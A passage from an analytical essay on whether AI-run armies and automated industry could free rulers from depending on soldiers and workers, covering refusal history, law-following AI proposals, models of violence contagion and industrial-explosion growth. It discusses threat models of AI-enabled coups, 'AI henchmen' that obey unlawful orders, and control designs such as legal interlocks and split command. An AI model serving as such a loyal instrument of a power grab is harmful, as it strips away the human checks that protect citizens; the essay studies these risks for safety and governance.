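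A simple version of the theory shows what their loyalty costs. Let R be the state's revenue, S the size of the selectorate and W the size of the winning coalition. A challenger who took over would have R/W to give each of his supporters. A supporter who deserts the present ruler has a W/S chance of being among them, so he can expect R/W × W/S, or R/S. The ruler must offer each supporter at least that much, so he spends W × R/S in total and can keep the rest, R(1 − W/S). If the selectorate is a million, loyalty costs him 1 per cent of revenue with a coalition of ten thousand and 50 per cent with a coalition of half a million. With the larger coalition, it becomes cheaper to provide things that benefit everyone, such as roads and public safety, than to pay each supporter.

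On these figures, a dictator with a small coalition gains very little money by automating his army and police, because he already keeps 99 per cent. He gains more by no longer depending on people who could desert him. Jessica Weeks, a political scientist who criticises the theory, argues that the elites around a dictator often have their own power and don't necessarily lose it when he falls. If she is right, human generals are more dangerous to him than the formula implies, and he has a stronger reason to replace them.

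*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point about officials: a dictator's supporters can abandon him, but he would no longer need them if AI that followed his commands ran the key functions of the state. Forethought adds that he could later replace even the people who helped him take power. During the transition, though, people would still have to repair the robots and run the data centres, and they would form a small coalition with a lot of leverage.

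Ordinary citizens have a different kind of leverage over the state, which needs their work and taxes. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans could lose influence without a sudden takeover, governments had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights because they needed educated workers and a motivated army.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects full automation to end this dependence. He compares the result with government in oil states, where rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and often do. He thinks automation "could make every state a petrostate". If machines did the work and produced the revenue, general strikes and tax revolts would fail. Oil states still need human guards, so a fully automated state would depend even less on its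 people.

Workers might not lose leverage steadily. Binder expects a rush to build robots would at first draw more people into factories, which would make a strike more damaging for a while. He also considers an economy in which people still do one task in twenty. In principle, those workers could stop everything by walking out. But Binder says that if labour were short, people displaced from the other tasks could fill the remaining jobs. A government could use the same people to break a strike. This all depends on AI that can do nearly all human work, and Binder says current systems are not close to that.

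### How much violence refusal has prevented

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, and finds that the nonviolent ones succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. One explanation it gives is that large unarmed movements are better at getting soldiers, police and officials to change sides, which makes the movements more likely to succeed.

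These success rates do not measure the effect of defections. And if Singh is right that soldiers join the side they expect to win, some defect because the uprising is already succeeding.

Individual cases show the mechanism better, though their outcomes differ. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government while thousands of armed police, soldiers and militiamen stood ready. Local officials and commanders held them back, no one fired, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In mid-May of the same year, Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused an order to bring his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law. His superiors removed him and sent the army in without him. On 3 and 4 June the troops killed at least several hundred people, and some estimates run into the thousands.

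One general's refusal made little difference in Beijing because the officers under him obeyed his replacement. In Moscow the plotters held back because they expected their troops to refuse. The effect of expected refusal is easy to miss in the historical record because a ruler who doubts his army may never give the order, and nobody can count the deaths that would have followed.

People have also obeyed when refusing would have had few consequences for them. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a German reserve police battalion of about 500 men that shot some 1,500 Jews at Józefów in Poland in July 1942. The commander told the older men beforehand that anyone who did not feel up to the task could step out. About a dozen did. More found ways to avoid shooting as the day went on, but the battalion completed the massacre.

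This record does not support as strong a claim as Amodei needs for human refusal to be a dependable protection. Refusal can decide who rules when soldiers are unsure whether a government will survive, especially if they face large crowds of compatriots. It has done much less to protect a despised minority under a government that looks secure. Singular loyalty would therefore probably increase violence most in contests over control of the state. It would add less to atrocities that rulers have already found enough people to commit, though it could make them faster and cheaper. This does not settle whether a ruler who no longer fears his army would want to kill more people.

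### Machines that could refuse

People do not reliably refuse unlawful orders, so a machine built to reject them might do better. The idea predates current AI. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) cites work from 2015 and 2018 on "rebel agents", systems that can decline an order and explain why.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to obey human laws. It defines these agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. In a Lawfare podcast, Cullen O'Keefe describes the alternative as "AI henchmen", perfectly loyal agents that will break the law for the person they serve. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before a government entrusts its powers to AI agents, someone must verify that the agents will obey the law even when told to break it.

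Machines could be better than soldiers at refusing abusive orders. A soldier who refuses may go to prison or be shot, and he may share his government's hatred of the victims. A well-designed machine would have neither problem. But copies of one model are more uniform than human soldiers, so a mistake in training, or a successful attempt to retrain the model, could corrupt every unit at once. An order to a human army depends on many people who think differently.

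Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies the central innovation of the law-following AI proposal as giving AI agents legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. Those duties may help a court deal with an agent that commits fraud, but they would do little against a successful coup, because the winners could control the courts. The AI system would have to refuse to take part while the coup was under way.

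One way to make a military AI system refuse is to add a separate mechanism that blocks certain actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal interlock that blocks any attack outside the mission plan, and a record of who authorised each attack. The commander and a legal officer still judge whether an attack distinguishes civilians from fighters and whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate. The interlock could stop a drone from striking the wrong village, but it would not stop a president who controls the people writing the mission plan from having them list the parliament as a target.

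A system that makes its own legal judgements would avoid this weakness but have others. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that AI might follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, and that current systems have limited ability to reason about law. If a dictator who controls the legislature legalises a massacre, even a law-following machine with perfect legal reasoning might carry it out, where some soldiers would have refused on moral grounds.

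A constitutional crisis is harder still. Suppose a president declares an emergency and suspends the legislature. The highest court rules the order void, the legislature votes to remove him, and he replies that neither had the authority to act. The president orders a robot outside the parliament building to clear it, while the successor chosen by the legislature orders the robot to protect it. An instruction to obey the law doesn't tell the robot what to do, because the two sides disagree about what the law is. A robot built always to obey the president would carry out his coup, while a few judges could use one built always to obey the court to depose an elected government. Standing still would favour whichever side has other forces nearby.

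Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar raise this difficulty without claiming to solve it. They want autonomous military systems to refuse some orders even when a commander insists the orders are legal, but they expect people to be reluctant to trust machines with that judgement. A plotter could also use AI to write legal justifications to persuade the machines. A narrow rule, such as a ban on using force against legislators and judges, would cover the clearest cases and require less interpretation, though a plotter could try to get around it by having them arrested for invented crimes.

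These problems are a reason to limit how much force any one person can direct. Forethought's proposals for split command and several suppliers would partly restore the uncertainty that Singh describes. If five commanders each controlled a fifth of the machines, a plotter among them would again have to guess what the other four would do. But splitting command would slow action in war and create a risk that the commanders fight one another. Requiring two approvals for every order avoids that risk, but gives either approver a veto over national defence. Amodei suggests involving branches of government other than the executive, which would cause similar delays. Governments that fear a rival's faster machines will be tempted to drop all of these safeguards.

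### Automation of the decision to kill in late 2026

Weapons that choose targets without an operator have some precedent. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that any had killed someone in that mode. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in January 2023, required designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not require a person to approve each shot.

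In the February interview with CBS News, Amodei distinguished the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine from fully autonomous ones, which fire without human involvement. He said Anthropic had no evidence that the US military was using its models for fully autonomous weapons. This is only weak evidence that the military wasn't doing so, because the company could not directly see how its models were used. Business Today reports that language models helped US forces in Venezuela and the Middle East process intelligence and simulate operations. These uses speed up human decisions but don't replace the people who fire the weapons.

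Armies are also reducing the number of people needed to direct many weapons. According to DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, China's military demonstrated early in the year that one operator could control 200 drones, and SpaceX entered a Pentagon contest for voice-controlled swarms. Amodei's imagined army is 50,000 times larger than the Chinese swarm. A demonstration also does not show that a swarm would work against an enemy who jams its signals and shoots at it.

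The Cipher Brief's commentary *America Is Buying an Army It Cannot Command* (2026) says the US Army has committed to a million small drones by 2028, but the Pentagon has not decided who will authorise how they fire. Hegseth's September speech on weapons that attack without human intervention and his planned Autonomous Warfare Command suggest that he wants weapons to have more autonomy. But small drones cannot occupy a city, guard prisoners or run a police force, and large armed forces still depend on people for that work. A ruler who wanted to turn the army on his own country in late 2026 would still need a great many people to agree.

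## What it means for violence to compound

An army that needed no willing soldiers would free a ruler from one restraint, but it would not by itself make violence grow. For that, the argument relies on its third premise, that violence or the means of violence can lead to more of itself. The word "exponentially" makes this a claim about the rate of growth. A factory that makes 1,000 drones a year will have made 10,000 after ten years, but this growth is linear, because the factory makes no more drones in the tenth year than in the first. Its output compounds only if the drones increase the rate at which it can make new ones.

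### Capacity, threat and harm

The capacity to harm, the harm actually done, and the threat of harm can each grow while the other two stay the same or fall. The threat of harm is the danger people have reason to expect, either because someone has made a demand or because a crisis might escalate.

Nuclear weapons show how differently the capacity for violence, the threat of it and the deaths from it can change. Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen estimated in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the world had about 300 warheads in 1950, 20,000 in 1960 and 70,000 at the peak in 1986. In the 1950s the stock doubled roughly every 20 months. Deaths from nuclear weapons in war stayed at zero throughout. The threat was probably greatest during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the world had fewer than half as many warheads as in 1986.

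Harm can also grow without much new capacity. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed largely with machetes, clubs and ordinary guns murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days. The weapons were mostly old and simple, but more people had become willing to use them.

Capacity still matters because a large arsenal increases the harm a single decision can do. Eighty years without nuclear war do not rule out one that kills many people within hours.

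### Self-replication

The simplest way to compound is for a stock to make copies of itself. If N is the size of the stock and r its growth rate, then it grows by rN in each unit of time and doubles at regular intervals. Real stocks run short of materials, energy or space. The usual way to represent such a ceiling, K, is the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The term in brackets is close to 1 while the stock is small and falls towards 0 as the stock approaches K, so growth slows, which is called saturation. Suppose 1,000 machines can copy themselves and at first double in number every year.

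| Year | Machines with no ceiling | Machines with a ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 31,000 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 506,000 |
| 15 | 32,768,000 | 970,000 |

In year five the two cases look almost the same, so early growth is a poor guide to where growth will end. Raising the ceiling also delays the slowdown less than one might expect. If K were ten million instead of one million, the stock would reach half its limit only about three years and four months later, because multiplying by ten takes 3.3 doublings. How quickly robots could actually double depends on factories and supply chains.

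### Triggering

Acts of violence do not copy themselves as machines might, but one act can provoke another through revenge, imitation or the encouragement of success. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further acts that one act sets off directly. If R is 0.5, one act leads on average to half an act, which leads to a quarter of an act, and so on. The expected total, including the original act, is

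1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

as long as R is below 1. This gives 2 acts in all at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. A small rise in R therefore matters much more near 1 than far below it. Going from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about a fifth of an act to the expected total, and going from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten.

The sum has no finite value when R is above 1. At R = 1.1, the tenth round of retaliation contains 2.6 acts on average and the fiftieth contains 117. The numbers keep growing until something changes R, such as arrests, a truce, or a shortage of targets or willing attackers. This threshold is a general property of these models. For example, *A Mixed Self-Exciting Process to Model Epileptic Seizures* (2026) states that when seizures bring on further seizures at a ratio of 1 or more, the expected size of a cluster is infinite.

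"Expected" means an average over many possible histories. If the number of acts that each act triggers follows a Poisson distribution, as is usually assumed, about four chains in ten would die out by chance even with R at 1.5. So a violent incident that led to nothing is weak evidence that R is low.

R also doesn't measure how quickly retaliation happens. If each round takes an hour instead of a month, the violence runs its course far sooner, but with an R of 0.5 the expected total is still two acts.

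### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, wrote down the best-known model of rivals who react to each other. In *Arms and Insecurity*, which appeared in 1960 after his death, x and y stand for the armaments of two countries:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The reaction rates k and l measure how strongly each country arms in response to the other's weapons. The restraint rates a and b measure how strongly the cost of each country's own weapons limits further arming. The constants g and h stand for grievances and ambitions that would make a country arm even if its rival had no weapons. The arms race escalates without limit if kl is greater than ab, and levels off if kl is smaller.

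If two identical countries have a reaction rate of 0.4 per year, a restraint rate of 0.5 and a grievance term of 10, their arms race is stable because the product of their reaction rates (0.16) is less than the product of their restraint rates (0.25). Both countries end up with 100 units of arms. If both are above or below that level by the same amount, the gap halves about every seven years. If the reaction rate rises to 0.6, the product of the reaction rates becomes 0.36, which exceeds 0.25. The arsenals then no longer settle at any level, and eventually they double about every seven years.

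If machines make everything happen ten times faster, the reaction rate in the stable case becomes 4 and the restraint rate 5. The product of the two sides' reaction rates is then 16 and that of their restraint rates is 25, so the race is still stable, and a departure from the resting level now halves in about eight months. The resting level remains 100 if the grievance term also rises tenfold. Multiplying all four rates by ten multiplies both products by a hundred, so the larger product stays larger. Speed alone therefore does not make a stable rivalry explosive in this model, but it makes an unstable one much more dangerous, since arsenals that doubled every seven years would double every eight months.

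AI might not speed up everything equally. Software could detect a rival's new weapons and order more within hours, while a legislature still votes on the budget once a year and the public takes as long as it does now to tire of the expense. If only the reaction rates in the stable example rose tenfold, their product would be 16, while the product of the restraint rates would still be 0.25. One country alone could make the race unstable by raising its reaction rate from 0.4 to anything above 0.625. So someone who argues that AI will make rivalry explosive needs evidence that it strengthens reaction more than restraint, not just that it makes everything faster.

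Richardson tested his equations on the years before the First World War. The combined military spending of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from about £200 million in 1909 to almost £290 million in 1913, and the increases fitted his model closely. But many curves would fit so few annual figures. A model with constant rates is hard to fit to the Cold War, since the stock of warheads rose steeply, then slowly, and then fell by more than 80 per cent. Richardson said that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Governments sometimes do stop to think, and they can sign treaties that change the rates.

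The model is also about weapons, which means that it describes the capacity to harm. Nothing in it says when either country will attack.

### What the data on triggering show

R is hard to measure because violent acts can cluster without causing one another. A hot weekend or a withdrawal of troops may produce a burst of shootings, none of which provoked the next. Researchers try to separate triggered violence from this kind of clustering with self-exciting models, also called Hawkes processes. These models treat the rate of events as a background rate plus a temporary rise after each event, as seismologists do with earthquakes and aftershocks. R is then roughly the share of events that earlier events triggered.

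Estimates of how much violence is triggered by earlier violence depend heavily on what the model assumes about the background rate, which is the rate of incidents not triggered by earlier ones. In *Self-Exciting Point Process Models of Civilian Deaths in Iraq*, Lewis, Mohler and colleagues studied 2,278 deadly incidents in Karkh, a district of Baghdad, between 2003 and 2007. When they assumed a constant background rate, the model attributed 94 per cent of the incidents to triggering, because nothing else in the model could account for the war getting worse. When they let the background rate vary, the figure was 36 per cent, and the model fitted the data much better.

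Lewis and colleagues also write that each incident caused between 0.9 and 1 more on average, which would put Karkh on the edge of runaway growth. But their best-fitting model multiplies the coefficient they are interpreting by a weight of about 0.36, so the true R in that model is also about 0.36, and each initial incident led to a total of roughly 1.6, including itself.

Mohler (2013) also tried to separate contagion from shared causes, in *Modeling and estimation of multi-source clustering in crime and security data*. His model lets the background rate vary at random and also lets events trigger others. He first ran it on simulated data with no contagion, and at busy times it still attributed up to a sixth of events to triggering. His estimate of 12 per cent for attacks in Israel could therefore mean that there was no triggering. His estimate of 50 per cent for Northern Ireland, where the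 effect of an attack lasted about nine weeks, is much harder to dismiss. For Fallujah, Mohler estimated 23 per cent and Lewis and colleagues estimated 40 per cent, although both used Iraq Body Count records for the same years.

Violence can also cross borders. *Parametric inference for the discretely observed multivariate Hawkes process* (2025) examines attacks from 2018 to mid-2021 in two Afghan provinces and the neighbouring Pakistani province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. An attack on the Pakistani side triggered, on average, about 0.44 attacks on the Afghan side, typically after a month, while attacks triggered within the same region followed within hours. In the model, the background rate of attacks, meaning those not triggered by earlier ones, rose sharply in the Afghan provinces towards the end of the period, as American forces left and counter-terrorism weakened.

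Studies of American cities generally find weaker triggering. Loeffler and Flaxman (2016), in *Is Gun Violence Contagious?*, used microphones that located 9,410 shootings in Washington, including many that nobody had reported to the police. They estimated R at 0.13, so 100 initial shootings would become about 115 in total. The extra shots came within about 126 metres and ten minutes of the first, which looks more like one gunfight than an epidemic. Gangs are a partial exception. Brantingham, Yuan and Herz (2020), in *Is Gang Violent Crime More Contagious than Non-Gang Violent Crime?*, found that gang violence in South Los Angeles triggered twice as many further crimes as other violence, with little or no spread between the two.

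A rise in violence need not mean a rise in R. Shootings increased in American cities in 2020, and *Is the recent surge in violence in American cities due to contagion?* (Brantingham, Carter and colleagues, 2021) compared four of those cities. R went up in Philadelphia and Los Angeles, went down in New York and did not change detectably in Chicago. In all four cities, most shootings were not triggered by an earlier one.

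| Place and years | Events | R, approximately | Acts in all per initial act | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland, 1970–1993 | Terrorist attacks | 0.50 | 2.0 | Mohler |
| Afghan–Pakistani border, 2018–2021 | Terrorist attacks | 0.42 | 1.7 | *Parametric inference for the discretely observed multivariate Hawkes process* |
| Karkh, Baghdad, 2003–2007 | Deadly incidents | 0.36 | 1.6 | Lewis and colleagues |
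| New York, 2016–2020 | Shootings | 0.30 | 1.4 | Brantingham and colleagues |
| Chicago, 2016–2020 | Shootings | 0.15 | 1.2 | Brantingham and colleagues |
| Washington, 2010–2012 | Gunfire | 0.13 | 1.15 | Loeffler and Flaxman |
| Israel, 2001–2010 | Terrorist attacks | 0.12 | 1.1 | Mohler |

The figure for Chicago is in serious doubt. In preliminary results for 2016 to 2018, Loeffler attributed 76 per cent of the city's gun violence to triggering, over an average of 72 days, and considered this consistent with drawn-out retaliation. That would mean about four acts for each initial one. Brantingham and colleagues concede that their method, which looks for further shootings nearby, may miss effects that spread across a city.

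All of these estimates are below 1. Violence does provoke more violence, but in these places each chain tended to die out. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because no conflict can keep R above 1 for years without running out of people, so an average over a long period will nearly always be below 1 and could conceal a few weeks of explosive growth. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) points out that the strength of triggering varies with local politics and may change over time. The studies also count incidents rather than deaths, so in the Iraqi data a car bomb that killed fourteen people counts the same as a shooting that killed one.

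### The sizes of wars

Wars vary far more in size than in most other respects. In *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels*, Richardson sorted violent conflicts between about 1820 and 1950 by death toll, from single murders to the world wars. The two world wars accounted for about three-fifths of all the deaths.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018). Above about 7,000 battle deaths, the sizes of these wars follow a power law. The chance that a war exceeds a given size is proportional to that size raised to a fixed power, here about −0.53. A war that has killed 10,000 soldiers has about a 30 per cent chance of killing 100,000, and a war that has killed 100,000 has the same chance of killing a million. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Its average is very unstable,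 because one enormous war can outweigh all the others.

A process that compounds and then stops at a random moment would produce this pattern, as William Reed and Barry Hughes showed in 2002 for power laws in general. If a war's death toll doubles every month and the war has a 31 per cent chance of ending in any given month, a tenfold increase takes 3.3 months, and the chance that the war lasts that much longer is about 30 per cent. The record is therefore compatible with wars that grow exponentially while they last, but it doesn't prove that they do. Countries vary enormously in size, and a war between two large ones can kill more people than a war between two small ones without any feedback.

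Researchers disagree about whether war is declining. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has fallen over the long run, and he put great weight on the absence of war between the major powers since the early 1950s. Clauset replied that we should expect long quiet periods when very large wars are rare. By his calculation, the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was similarly pessimistic in *Only the Dead* (2019). He accepted that states resorted to force less often after the Cold War, but he found no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate.

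Failing to detect a change doesn't show that nothing changed, especially with so few large wars. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård analysed the same kind of data in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020) with a method that also uses the smaller wars, and found that wars probably did become less deadly from around 1950. Their result is compatible with Clauset's, because his mainly concerns the largest wars, for which there is the least data.

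This dispute matters less for compounding than it might appear, because neither side claims that war deaths have grown exponentially over the past two centuries, although the capacity to harm grew enormously in that time. The heavy tail does suggest that a long peace gives little protection against one very large war, which could be catastrophic even if nothing compounded from one war to the next.

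### Harms that make one another worse

Bales gives a different reason to expect AI to make things much worse. In his polycrisis model, separate harms add to one another's damage. He thinks the total could be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential, though he argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate.

The harms interact mainly when one weakens society's ability to respond to another, which makes the second more damaging. If AI increases unemployment and inequality, the resulting unrest may leave governments less able to act. Frequent cyber attacks could use up the money and staff needed for other emergencies, much as Covid overloaded hospitals. Rich people who can protect themselves may see little reason to fix problems that others suffer, and disinformation may prevent the public from agreeing on what the problems are. The model starts from a world in which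 no single actor dominates, and Bales thinks extreme concentration of power is one possible outcome.

Interaction of this kind does not by itself produce exponential growth. Suppose two harms would each do 10 units of damage alone but 30 together. The combined damage is greater than the sum of the separate damages, as the model requires, but if nothing else changes, the damage next year will be 30 again.

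The harms must form a loop for damage to grow. Bales describes one in a footnote: disinformation makes society work less well, unemployment rises, more people become alienated, and alienated people are more susceptible to disinformation. The damage can still level off. If each trip around the loop adds half as much damage as the one before, an initial 10 units become 20 in total, by the same arithmetic as R = 0.5. If each trip adds the same amount, damage grows linearly. It grows exponentially only if each trip adds more than the last by a constant factor. Bales says loops are most worrying when the intensification fades slowly or not at all. He does not estimate how quickly it would fade, and it is hard to see how anyone could at present.

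Harms may also weaken one another. He grants that dramatic accidents could lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other dangers, but he sets such effects aside because he is interested in how things could go badly wrong. *Converging Risks*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, finds that AI risk emerges from interactions across fields such as biosecurity, cyber operations and nuclear stability. That is a good reason to study these dangers together, but the report doesn't give a rate at which their combined damage would grow.

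### What a compounding mechanism has to show

Someone who claims that violence will compound should first say what reproduces, such as drones, territory, fear or retaliation, because that determines which of the three quantities is growing. More drones increase capacity, for example, while more retaliation is already an increase in harm.

How fast violence reproduces depends on how much new violence, or capacity for it, each unit produces and how long that takes. In Northern Ireland, for example, an attack produced about half a further attack, with effects that lasted roughly nine weeks. If the effects had lasted nine minutes instead, the violence would have been faster but would not have grown, because each attack would still have produced less than one more. Any argument that rests on the speed of AI therefore has to show that AI would also raise the number of further acts each act produces,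 or strengthen reaction more than restraint.

Finally, an account of compounding violence must include what limits the growth, and at what level. The limit could be a shortage of materials, the cost to the attacker, a lack of targets, or people who refuse to continue. The level matters because a shortage of metal that stops production at a million drones would not protect a country that 100,000 drones could overrun.

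## Weapons production that expands itself

Although a drone cannot build another drone, a robot could help build a factory that makes both drones and robots. Writers on advanced AI expect this to lead to an industrial explosion, meaning rapid growth in physical output once machines can build the machines that do the work. This would increase the capacity to harm, but it might not increase the harm people actually do. The war in Ukraine offers some evidence on this question.

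### From directed workers to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, starts with AI that can do office work but has no robots. The AI could still direct human workers, who would wear cameras and microphones so that it could follow their work and advise them. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better individual work would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. They round the total to a tenfold gain. This gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

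Robots would then gradually take over the physical work. Once they could do all of it, including making more robots, growth could compound. A network of factories, rather than any single robot, would do the copying by making the parts, the machines that make the parts, and the machines that make those machines. The note also describes a much more speculative stage in which tiny machines double in number within days or weeks, as fruit flies can.

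The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate it would take about a year with full automation and today's physical technology. One of their methods compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturing added value equal to about half of its physical capital. If all that value had been new factories and machines, the capital would have doubled in about two years, and better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less.

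Their other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000, works day and night and is twice as productive as an average worker would do about $240,000 of work a year, enough to cover its cost in five months. But growth on this scale requires new factories, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Using cheap AI labour to produce the robots lowers it to about one year.

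Both estimates are rough, and the note's appendix ends with a longer figure of "a few years". Davidson told a reader of *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong that the analysis assumes people reinvest everything they produce. They reinvest about a fifth today, and at that rate each doubling would take five times as long.

Growth could also speed up as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If that takes three doublings, and the first three take three years, the next three would take 18 months and the three after that nine months. Continued indefinitely, this pattern would fit an infinite number of doublings into six years, which is physically impossible, so some limit would have to stop it. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight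 reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots. The world had fewer than 100,000 when they wrote, so the number would have to double about thirty times to reach this limit, which is too distant to protect anyone.

### Binder's calculation

In the August 2026 article on full automation, Binder uses much more detailed data to reach a similar figure. The technical work behind the article is in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, his series of posts on LessWrong.

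Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining needed to make a given amount of aluminium. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry has. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how quickly industry could mobilise for war.

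If nobody consumes anything and all industries grow at the same rate, their output has to satisfy

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry. Ax is what production uses up, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital needed to grow at rate g. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest possible g, the fastest rate at which the economy can copy itself.

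Suppose an economy makes only machines, and machines worth 100 produce new ones worth 80 each year. Production uses up 10 and another 10 replace worn-out machines, which leaves 60 to add to the stock. If the new machines start work immediately, growth compounds and the stock doubles in about 14 months. Today's economy cannot grow like this because extra factories would have no one to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of output, and most investment only replaces what has worn out. Robots would remove this limit because factories could make the workers too.

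Binder finds that a fully automated economy would double roughly every year. The table shows how the estimate changes as he adds costs and delays, assuming factories run around the clock, as they might in wartime.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers replace workers at a cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
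| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Households consume almost half of output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The article gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, which seems to leave out the delays and higher resource costs. The price of robots has a limited effect because robot manufacturing and data centres would make up only about 2 per cent of output in the fastest-growing economy, while machinery would rise from 1 to 17 per cent. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time in the second row would rise to 18 months.

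An economy that makes mostly consumer goods and services cannot switch to this pattern quickly. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change industry by industry while keeping household consumption at its present level. In this model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts low. Electricity output takes about four years to double, then only about two more to double again. The first doubling is slow because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. The number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions in the first few years. Converting existing shops and offices to industrial use would save a few months at most. A country that automated before its rivals would therefore spend several years with an economy not much larger than theirs.

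### Weapons or more factories

Suppose two equal powers are both past the slow early years. One doubles its output every 12 months, and the other, which consumes more, every 20 months. After one year, the first produces about a third more than the second. After five years, the first has doubled its output five times, to 32 times the starting level, and the second has doubled three times, to 8 times the starting level. The first power then has four times the industry of its rival. Binder points out that a two-year head start gives the same fourfold advantage if output doubles every year.

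These figures are for industrial output, and any output used for weapons can't be invested in growth. A drone at the front produces nothing, so in Binder's model it counts as consumption, like food or holidays.

Suppose two states each start with an output of 100 a year, which would double every year if they reinvested all of it. One spends half its output on weapons throughout, so its economy doubles only every two years. After four years it has weapons worth 433. The other reinvests everything for three years and makes only weapons in the fourth, which gives it 800. But at the end of the third year it has no weapons, and its rival has 264. Delaying rearmament produces a larger arsenal only if nobody attacks in the meantime, so a state that expects war soon has to give up growth to arm itself.

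### Energy, materials and building time

One objection is that energy production cannot expand itself quickly enough. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used to make it. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that today's solar power takes 1.6 years, and finds that solar would limit the growth of an all-electric economy more than any other industry. That economy could still double about every 17 months, because the first panels would supply energy for making more panels long before they had generated as much as their own production used.

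Binder also argues that future panels could take much less time to generate the energy used to make them. Most of a panel's mass protects it for decades outdoors, but a rapidly growing economy could use cheap panels that last one year. He estimates that these could generate that energy in about ten days, even with batteries and long power lines. After counting the factories needed to make the panels, he estimates that the energy supply could double in ten days to a month. This design exists only on paper and relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale, so the 17-month figure is a better guide to the early years.

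Raw materials could be a tighter constraint. Another reader said that opening a mine typically takes more than a decade of exploration and feasibility studies, nearly two years of planning and permits, and 2.6 years of construction and start-up. Davidson replied that a delay does not cap growth. If the number of robots doubles every year and a mine takes three years to build, the number of mines would have to grow eightfold every three years. The reply works for construction, provided investors order mines years in advance. It is less convincing about exploration, because nobody can order a mine before finding a deposit.

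Binder treats scarcity as a rise in cost. Mining is about 1 per cent of output, so even if all mining, including oil and gas, needed twice as much capital, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.70. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown about fourfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to about a year and a half. But paying more does not help if an essential input cannot arrive in time. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that the most advanced chips might be such an input. Binder doubted it because chips are a small part of the capital required, but said he had not investigated the question in detail.

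Construction delays cost more in a fast-growing economy, because capital tied up in a half-built factory could have been producing more capital. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a simple model with one industry. If a is the growth rate without delays and T is the construction time in years, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gT)

With a = 0.8 and a one-year delay, the growth rate g is 0.49, so the doubling time rises from about 10 months to 17. If better machines raised a tenfold, g would rise only to about 1.6, a little over three times its earlier value. Faster machines therefore speed up growth much less if factories still take a year to build. Most factories take one to two years, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder thinks redesigned production could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, but he assumes that robot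 crews match the fastest construction times achieved so far and face no permit delays.

### Work that only people can do

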